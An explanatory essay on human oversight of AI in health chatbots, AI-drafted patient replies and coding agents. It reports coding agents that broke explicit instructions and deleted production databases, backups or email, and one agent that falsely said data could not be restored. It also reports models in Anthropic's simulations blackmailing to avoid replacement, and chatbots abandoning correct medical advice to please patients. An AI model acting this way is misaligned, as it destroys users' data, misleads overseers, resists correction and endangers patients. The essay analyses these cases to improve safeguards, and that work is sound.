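Clive Flashman of Patient Safety Learning, a British organisation, wants to teach the public to use these tools. His paper *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026) treats the conversation itself as the thing to improve. Some lessons would be easy to teach, such as asking open questions, describing when and how a symptom began, and mentioning existing illnesses and medicines even if these seem unrelated. In a survey reported in Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?*, 78% of respondents did not know that the wording of a question affects the answer. More than half had reworded a health question because they disliked the first reply, which is a way to get a more welcome answer rather than a more accurate one. MD Live, which commissioned the survey, sells online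 medical appointments and has an interest in such findings.

General advice like this can't tell patients which detail is decisive in their own case. Doctors spend years learning that, and they ask questions rather than expect patients to arrive with a complete account. The same ignorance makes it harder for users to check the answer, because someone who doesn't know that sudden onset matters won't notice that the reply has ignored it. Bean told the *New York Times* that the burden should not necessarily fall on users, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. The instruction that Hua and colleagues tested also supports this view, because it changed the models' behaviour but was written by people who understood medical interviews, not by patients.

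### Newer models and better tools

The models tested in the trial are old, and OpenAI has withdrawn the one it supplied. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that current ChatGPT models are significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Those figures come from the company's internal data.

A trial that also used GPT-4o poses a more serious challenge to the Oxford result. Okaz's *دراسة حديثة*, a Saudi newspaper report on a study in *Nature Health*, describes 2,400 adults in China without medical training who answered questions about invented respiratory cases. Researchers randomly assigned them to use ordinary web search or LungDiag, a chatbot that combines GPT-4o with specialist knowledge of lung disease. LungDiag users answered 81.2% of the diagnosis questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for the search group. So a chatbot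 can help lay people even without a newer model. The advantage was much smaller on questions about the level of care needed, at 53.4% against 47.1%, and a tool built for one group of diseases has an easier task than a general chatbot.

A chatbot can ask more questions than a doctor and still diagnose less accurately. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), GPT-4o and resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. GPT-4o took about twelve turns on average and diagnosed 28% of the cases correctly, while the doctors took about seven and diagnosed 48% correctly. *MedClarify* (2026) presents an agent that lists candidate diagnoses and then chooses questions that should reduce the uncertainty among them. In its developers' experiments, this raised diagnostic accuracy by up to about 27 percentage points.

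Users can also talk a current chatbot out of correct advice. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* reports on 700 simulated conversations about sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, with five free chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The invented patient either accepted the advice to see a doctor or played the symptoms down and refused tests, with the same medical facts in both versions. The chatbots maintained their advice in all 350 conversations where the patient accepted it, but in 64% of those where the patient resisted. That figure was 32% in a scenario where the patient had already fallen asleep at the wheel. This is the same sycophancy that the wording trials measured, but here the dangerous part of the prompt is the user's reassuring account of their own health.

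Simulated patients are a weak substitute for real ones. They can show that a particular failure occurs, but not how often it harms anyone. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing the participant, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. How well it did on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models on medical cases written both as exam-style questions and as ordinary patient messages, and concluded that the format accounts for part of the failure to recognise urgent cases.

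The Oxford participants were acting out invented scenarios, and Stanford researcher Ethan Goh objected in the *New York Times* that people may ask differently about their own health. Real patients can feel where the pain is and have more reason to persist, though they may also be frightened or too ill to read a long reply. The control group used the same scenarios, so the comparison between chatbot and search is fairer than either group's score alone. Evidence from actual patients is more encouraging but comes from a supervised setting. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes 98 patients who each talked to Google's medical chatbot AMIE before seeing a doctor. Clinicians watched the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, although they noted one invented statement and clarified points in five cases.

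### Notices that tell users to check

Many chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" and advise users to check important information. There is little evidence that these notices change what people do. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes them as ineffective based on ratings by 52 mostly young and well-educated people, but the researchers did not record whether participants read the notice or checked anything. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested a fixed disclaimer on every piece of advice, suggests that such notices may work best for new users and short sessions. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey, most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes. They disliked vague reminders and preferred specific instructions such as "double-check for accuracy", though people may ignore even a notice they like.

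Getting people to check a chatbot's answers solves only part of the problem. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied too much on the chatbot. Some asked the same chatbot to confirm its own answer. Others looked elsewhere, but the chatbot's first answer influenced how they searched.

Checking answers against sources seems to work better, when people do it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered correctly on 11 occasions when ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and on seven of those they had checked sources. One participant had accepted a calculation based on the wrong size for a Go board until the sources showed the mistake. But participants rarely requested sources that weren't supplied, so a developer could probably achieve more by including sources with every answer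 than by adding another warning. Medical advice would still be harder to check, because a source could confirm everything GPT-4o wrote about ordinary headaches without revealing that the patient hadn't mentioned that the headache began suddenly.

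## AI agents that broke explicit instructions

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can do harm without anyone following its advice, because it carries out actions itself. Users therefore often tell agents not to take certain actions, or to ask before taking them. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent deleted data despite such instructions. Most public information about these incidents comes from the people whose data was deleted, although a company confirmed the deletion in two of them.

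### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After several days of work, he declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. He also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

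The agent could change the live data anyway because Replit then used one database for both testing and live use, according to SaaStr's own account. Lemkin's team had never imagined this. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss when he returned to the project, according to a Fast Company report excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

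The agent then falsely told him that nobody could restore the data. Replit's rollback function brought the records back. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). He announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. The deletion is therefore well established, but the number and wording of the instructions come from Lemkin's account and screenshots. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters and links them to the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked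 data, told fibs* (2025) quotes the same number alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with fictional people. Lemkin returned to the service and tried another freeze on 20 July. By his account, the agent broke it seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such platforms.

### An OpenClaw agent and a Meta researcher's inbox

Summer Yue directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026 she tried OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. She ran it on a Mac Mini and gave it access to her email, according to Gizmodo.

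Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced Yue's posts on his blog. Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had been working well on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting emails in bulk. In a comment in one of its commands, the agent proposed a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep.

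At 6:00 pm Yue wrote from her phone to ask what the agent was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The agent afterwards apologised and promised not to do it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Such a promise only adds text to the conversation and doesn't change what the agent can do.

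The only evidence for this case is Yue's posts and screenshots. It is unclear from the posts Willison reproduces whether she recovered the emails or whether OpenClaw's developers replied. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may well have recovered them.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it found login details that didn't match. To fix this, it decided to delete a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.

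To do that, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation on the account. A single request deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

The instructions in this case were standing rules. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against guessing and another that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", with an exception for commands the user requests. Crane considers these consistent with Cursor's system prompt and his own project's rules. Git tracks versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, doesn't cover a storage volume. But a programmer would probably have understood that it applied even more strongly to the database.

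The agent's explanation may not describe the process that led to the deletion, because the agent produced it afterward, when Crane asked for its reasons. Calling it a confession, as Crane does, gives it too much weight. Replit's agent was wrong about rollback, which is a much simpler matter than why an agent acted as it did.

Crane alerted Railway on X within ten minutes. The newest backup he could restore was three months old, and on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from his clients, who had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

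Railway recovered all the data and the customer is running again, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. He adds that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. He confirms that the token gave access to the whole account and that Railway's programming interface (API) deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it. He and Crane disagree about whether Crane could have avoided this. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane is the only source for the agent's task, its rules and its explanation, and his post doesn't mention a reply from Cursor about the incident.

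### How a clear instruction fails

An agent's model, like a chatbot's, receives instructions as text, but that text is mixed with the files the agent has opened and the results of earlier commands. Training makes the model more likely both to respect a prohibition and to finish the job, and when the two conflict, it sometimes breaks the prohibition. PocketOS's agent could have reported the mismatched login and waited, but it deleted the volume, which looked like a way to finish the job.

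An agent may also lose an instruction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue believes that her large inbox triggered compaction and that the summary kept the task but left out her instruction to wait for her permission. Her test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so testing the instruction there could not have exposed the problem. Agents are most likely to lose instructions this way on large jobs, where they can also do the most damage.

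Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages Yue sent from her phone afterward. Some agents may read new messages only after finishing a series of commands, but her posts don't establish the cause. Yue was a human on the loop and noticed the fault within minutes, but the only way she had at hand to intervene was to send the agent another instruction.

A vague request leaves the agent to decide how far to go. People who ask an agent to fix a login problem seldom list the acceptable methods. Abdelwahab observes that nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a database, and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards another goal. Prohibitions can also have gaps, as the rule about git did. A ban on all destructive actions would close that gap, but the agent would still have to recognise which actions are destructive. According to its own explanation, the PocketOS agent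 had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

Nothing outside the model enforced the instructions. Railway's system confirmed that the token was valid but had no information about Crane's rules. It treated the request like one from any script that programmers write to manage their servers. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the rules.

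### Anthropic's experiment with added prohibitions

Incident reports can't show how often instructions work, because people don't report the cases where an agent obeyed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an experiment in simulated companies to measure the effect of adding prohibitions to a model's instructions (*Agentic Misalignment*, June 2025). Each model acted as an agent that could read internal emails and send its own. In one scenario, the emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that an executive was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair for blackmail.

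Researchers tested 16 models from several developers. A chart reproduced by Willison shows blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for both GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then added direct prohibitions to the prompt. According to The Decoder, these included instructions not to use personal affairs "as leverage" and not to disclose confidential information outside the company.

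Adding the prohibitions cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. Its rate of corporate espionage (leaking secrets to a competitor) fell less, from 96% to 75%. The prohibitions described both behaviours, so a gap in their wording can't easily explain the remaining cases.

These percentages don't estimate how often models behave harmfully in an ordinary office. Anthropic built the scenarios so that the model could avoid replacement or reach its goal only by causing harm, whereas a real agent can usually ask someone. The Decoder reports that the models mostly behaved safely when the scenario contained neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. The artificial setting may also have lowered some rates, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it classified the situation as real.

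Newer models do better on this kind of test. In a later post on its safety training, Anthropic reports that training a model on conversations in which it advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced the rate of such behaviour to zero. The company considers its models substantially better aligned since Claude Opus 4.5, but this is its assessment of its own products, and the PocketOS agent ran on the version after Opus 4.5. Deleting the wrong volume to repair a login is also a different failure from blackmail, so training that prevents blackmail may do little to prevent it.

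Anthropic has since run further simulations on newer models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some, a model disobeyed a user's instructions so that it could protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. Outside simulations, agents at AI laboratories have also exceeded the scope of their tasks.

### The Replit deletion with enforced limits

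An enforced limit is a control outside the model that blocks or reverses an action regardless of what the model has read or written. The Replit incident shows how different limits would change the outcome if Lemkin declared his freeze, the queries came back empty, and the agent issued the same command to delete the records.

If the agent's login allows it only to read the database, the database rejects the command and returns an error. The 2,400 or so records remain, however many times the agent retries. But the agent also can't correct a misspelt name or add a new company, so Lemkin has to make those changes himself or temporarily give it more access.

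If the agent had been working on a separate test database, the command would have deleted only test data. Lemkin would have lost perhaps an hour of work, and his live records would have been safe until he published the next version of the app. Replit now works roughly this way. According to its documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and sees live data only through a read-only copy. But when a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the test database, including deleted tables, carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so protection then depends on the user, who may not know what a database table is.

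If a backup is the only safeguard, the agent can still delete the live records, and the owner then has to restore them, which is roughly what happened to Lemkin. Anything entered since the last copy is lost. The owner also has to know that the backup exists, and Lemkin nearly gave up on his because he believed the agent.

Limits can fail as well. PocketOS had a separate staging environment and backups, but the token gave the agent access to production from staging, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion. A delay before the deletion became permanent would have let Crane reverse it that Friday afternoon. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours, as those made on its website already could. Software that enforces a limit may also have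 faults. Crane cites a Cursor employee's admission in December 2025 of a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan.

Lemkin and Crane each had less protection than they thought. Lemkin assumed there were two databases, and Crane assumed a token for domains could only manage domains. Advice to set up better limits would not have helped either of them much, because they had no reason to suspect that any protection was missing. The tool provider or hosting company is in a better position to fix this, by making the safer setting the default.

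### What instructions are still good for

An agent needs permission to make changes to do much work, and once it has that permission, the user can only specify which changes they want through instructions. Yue could have prevented the incident by giving her agent read-only access while it drew up its suggestions, then allowing deletion after she had approved the list. But a mail system's permissions can't express that she wants to keep messages from her landlord and delete the newsletters, so she would still have needed to tell the agent that in words.

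Instructions also lower the number of accidents, even when they leave some. If an agent has a probability *p* of destroying something important in any one task, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* independent tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that *p* is 1 in 400 without an instruction and 1 in 1,000 with one, about the same proportional drop as the prohibitions produced in blackmail. Over 1,000 tasks, the instruction cuts the expected number of accidents from 2.5 to 1. That is a large benefit for ten seconds of writing, and if each accident takes an hour to repair, the instruction may be all the protection the user needs. But the chance of at least one accident falls only from about 92% to 63%, which is still too high a risk for the only copy of a company's bookings.

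If an enforced limit also blocks 99% of the destructive commands, the chance of an accident over the same 1,000 tasks drops to about 2.5% without the instruction and 1% with it. Most of the reduction comes from the limit, but the instruction still removes more than half of the remaining risk if the limit works equally well in both cases.

For actions that nobody can undo, Crane wants a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. A box that asks for the word DELETE would not be enough, because the agent could type it. His proposal requires a person to approve only a few rare commands, which is much less demanding than approving every command.

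## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

In hospitals that use AI to answer patients' messages, a doctor approves every reply. Patients write through a portal, a secure messaging service attached to their medical record. A language model drafts a reply, and the doctor sends it, edits it or writes a new one. The doctor has the medical knowledge that the participants in the Oxford trial lacked. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI in this way, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

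Hospitals hope that the drafts will save time. In NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), the family doctor and researcher Tim Burdick says that roughly 500 messages a week keep doctors like him working until 9:30 pm. Doctors with this workload have very little time for the careful reading that the safeguard depends on.

### A simulated inbox with four faulty drafts

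Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician reviewed AI drafts replying to 18 patient messages, made any changes they wanted and "sent" the replies. Four of the drafts contained an error.

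One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, which could lead a patient to ask for or take the wrong one, though a pharmacist might notice. Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, so a patient might skip a dose or get it at the wrong time. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, which can travel to the lungs and kill. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. A family that followed this advice might have kept the child at home while the condition got worse.

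According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected them all.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts without changing anything, so for each error, at least four physicians edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would therefore overestimate how well its doctors review them.

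In a survey after the task, 15 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 18 trusted them and 19 found them helpful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They add that a doctor may also find it harder to think of another diagnosis once a draft offers a plausible one.

The sample is too small to give a precise miss rate. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 82%. A different set of four errors might also have been easier or harder to spot.

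Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, probably far more than in a working system. People are more likely to miss errors when they are rare, so the study should overestimate how many errors doctors catch in practice. However, 18 messages are too few for doctors to learn to distrust the drafts, as they might after months of finding a fault in every fifth one.

The artificial inbox could also have biased the result in either direction. The physicians may have tried less hard than usual because no patient would come to harm, and they couldn't draw on years of knowing the patient. Both would make them miss more errors than in practice. But they also knew they were being studied and didn't have a full waiting room, which could have made them miss fewer. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

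More seriously, no comparison group answered the same messages without drafts. Some of the physicians might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Randomised trials can separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which covered prompting and the critical evaluation of outputs. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

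Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained an error, so the gap on those cases was probably closer to 28 points, assuming the two groups did equally well on the rest. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

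Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports on a second trial, which tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for its advice on each case. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues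 scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A portal could show such warnings without taking much of the doctor's time. But they work only if the other models detect the error, and errors inserted by researchers may be easier to detect than a mistake that several models share. A reply with a shared mistake would get a green light, and the doctor might then check it less carefully than if the portal showed no light.

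Experience partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. The product was simulated and didn't involve a language model, so these percentages don't carry over to text. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Less experienced doctors, who have the most to gain from AI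 advice, are therefore also likely to be worst at rejecting it when it is wrong.

### How much editing the drafts need

Most faults in a draft are not dangerous, but fixing them takes the reviewer's time. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated this work using 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their clinicians at a rural American health system. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of the exchanges and ran their tests on 700 messages. Of these, 100 were partly synthetic so that the researchers could send them to commercial models without exposing patients' data.

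In these tests, an automated judge compared each draft with a reply a clinician had written, and no doctor edited the drafts. The judge counted the content that matched, the content the clinician would have to delete and the content they would have to add. The researchers calculated precision, recall and F1 from these counts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the best result among the commercial models, using a prompt that listed what good replies contain, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and a backup plan. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician would have had to delete about four fifths of the average draft and add more than half of what they wanted to write. The combined F1 score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

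Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the university's own account, attributes that reduction to adapting the models to how physicians communicate. However, the score compares having a draft with having none, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 0.25 without adaptation. The longer prompt raised Gemini's score from 0.23 but lowered Claude's to 0.22, so a deployer would have to test such a prompt on its own model.

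A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad draft. One clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as the draft for another clinician's. Doctors evidently write such different replies that no general draft could match them all closely.

The models' drafts included questions less often than clinicians' replies did, and assessments and treatment plans more often, which matters for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while such questions appeared in 2% and 5% of drafts from the three smaller models without adaptation. Those drafts included a medical assessment in 89% of cases, compared with 34% for clinicians, and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 19%. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft included a suggestion that she might need to adjust her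 diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

The Oxford researchers and Hua and colleagues found the same fault in chatbots that talk directly to patients. A reviewer can easily overlook it because nothing in the sentence about diet is false. To notice the missing question, the doctor has to think about the patient's message independently of the draft, which takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save. Further training considerably raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms, to 29%.

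Sarah Preum, who co-led the study, warns of doctors "playing AI janitor". Burdick guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content, and says colleagues already save about a quarter of their time on short messages. The team has not yet measured editing time directly.

Evidence from live systems is mixed. NYU Stern describes a portal where clinicians started from the AI draft in only 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Those replies took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies from scratch, but reading unused drafts often cancelled out the saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption, a nearly universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Raters often considered the drafts as good as doctors' replies or better,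 particularly for empathy.

Hospitals can also improve the drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and preferred those from two models the institution managed itself over those from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software. They still had occasional concerns about the clinical advice.

### Draft quality multiplied by review

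The harm that reaches patients depends on both the drafts and the reviewers. If *q* is the share of drafts that would be harmful if sent unedited, and *m* is the share of those that reviewers miss, then

harmful replies sent = *q* × *m*

In an older study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Shan Chen and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's answers to 100 hypothetical patient queries with replies from six radiation oncologists, as TechTarget describes. They found that 7.1% of the drafts posed a risk of harm if nobody edited them, which gives a value for *q*. If doctors missed 70% of these, close to the miss rate in Biro's simulation, about 5 in 100 replies would go out harmful.

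This figure is only illustrative, because it combines a study of cancer care with one of primary care, and the physicians in the simulation never saw the drafts that the oncology researchers assessed. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so 7.1% is a historical value. The table shows how the result per 1,000 replies changes with better drafts or better review.

| Harmful drafts | Sent without review | Reviewers miss 70% | Reviewers miss 30% |
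|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 71 | 50 | 21 |
| 2% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

At a miss rate of 70%, review removes less than a third of the harm. Drafts with a 2% rate of harmful errors would be safer without review than the GPT-4 drafts are with it. To reach that 2% through review alone, doctors would have to cut their miss rate from 70% to 28%, and 20 hours of training did not prevent large losses in the Pakistani trial. Spending on better drafts may therefore help patients more than spending on urging doctors to read carefully.

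If harmful drafts fell from 7.1% to 2% of all drafts, the number of harmful replies sent per 1,000 drafts would drop from 50 to 18, even if the doctors' miss rate rose from 70% to 90%. Review remains valuable at every level of draft quality, because a reviewer who misses 30% of harmful drafts instead of 70% lets through fewer than half as many.

The table assumes that doctors start every reply from a draft. At the rate of use that NYU Stern reports, GPT-4's drafts would lead to about 10 harmful replies per 1,000 instead of 50, not counting any that doctors wrote themselves. Doctors presumably skip the drafts that look wrong, which would lower the number further, but this doesn't prevent harm from drafts that look plausible, such as a paragraph about stomach viruses.

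### Doctors also make mistakes without AI

Reviewed drafts should be compared with the replies that the same doctors would have written alone. If a share *b* of the replies that doctors write and send alone are harmful, drafts make patients less safe only when *q* × *m*, plus any new errors that doctors introduce while editing, exceeds *b*. Biro's simulation did not measure *b*, so it can't show whether the drafts made the physicians' replies worse.

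Several studies suggest that AI advice makes doctors better on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from an assistant called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Every physician answered alone first and there was no control group, so some of the gain may come from having a second look.

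In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, but whether they did so depended heavily on the citations. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. Checking sources helped lay users of ChatGPT catch its mistakes, but an expert may abandon a correct answer when a source only seems to support a wrong one.

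CORA may have been more accurate alone than the physicians were with its help. The published rates imply that CORA correctly answered about 87% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. Randomised trials show a similar pattern. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians worked on diagnoses with AI as a collaborator. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that they did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but not clearly better than the AI alone. It also describes two earlier trials with GPT-4, one that found no significant improvement in diagnosis and one in which doctors managed patients' care better but took longer.

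The most favourable evidence for review by doctors comes from cardiology. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists using AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, reported clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified these statements, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. However, the 6.5% excludes any inventions the cardiologists didn't notice, because it comes from their own reports. Specialists assessing a complex case also have more reason and time to check a claim than a family doctor with hundreds of messages.

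The order of work may explain part of the difference between CORA and the simulated inbox. CORA's users chose an answer before they saw the machine's, so any disagreement was obvious, while the physicians using the inbox got the draft along with the message. A portal could ask the doctor to note a likely cause in a few words before it shows the draft, although nobody has tested this on patient messages. If the note took ten seconds, it would use up about two fifths of the median 24 seconds saved per draft in the NYU figures.

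## Programmers supervising coding agents

A programmer who uses a coding agent has to check both the actions it takes while it works and the code it delivers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these checks separately, although the same person often does both within one task.

Many agents show a permission prompt before running a command, asking the user to approve it. This makes the user a human in the loop, like a doctor reviewing a drafted reply. But the doctor reads plain English, while the programmer often sees a single line of code, dozens or hundreds of times a day.

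### Approving one command at a time

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has measured how often people stop a dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

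The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a setting in which a classifier decides on actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were a poor backup.

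The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Many people probably don't read the prompts at all. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a different permission system, asked its 16 participants about their habits beforehand. Three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company that uses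 past clicks to decide what an agent may do in future could therefore grant permissions that the user never really considered.

Usage data suggest the same, though less clearly than they first appear to. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since users often just want the task done another way, but they evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

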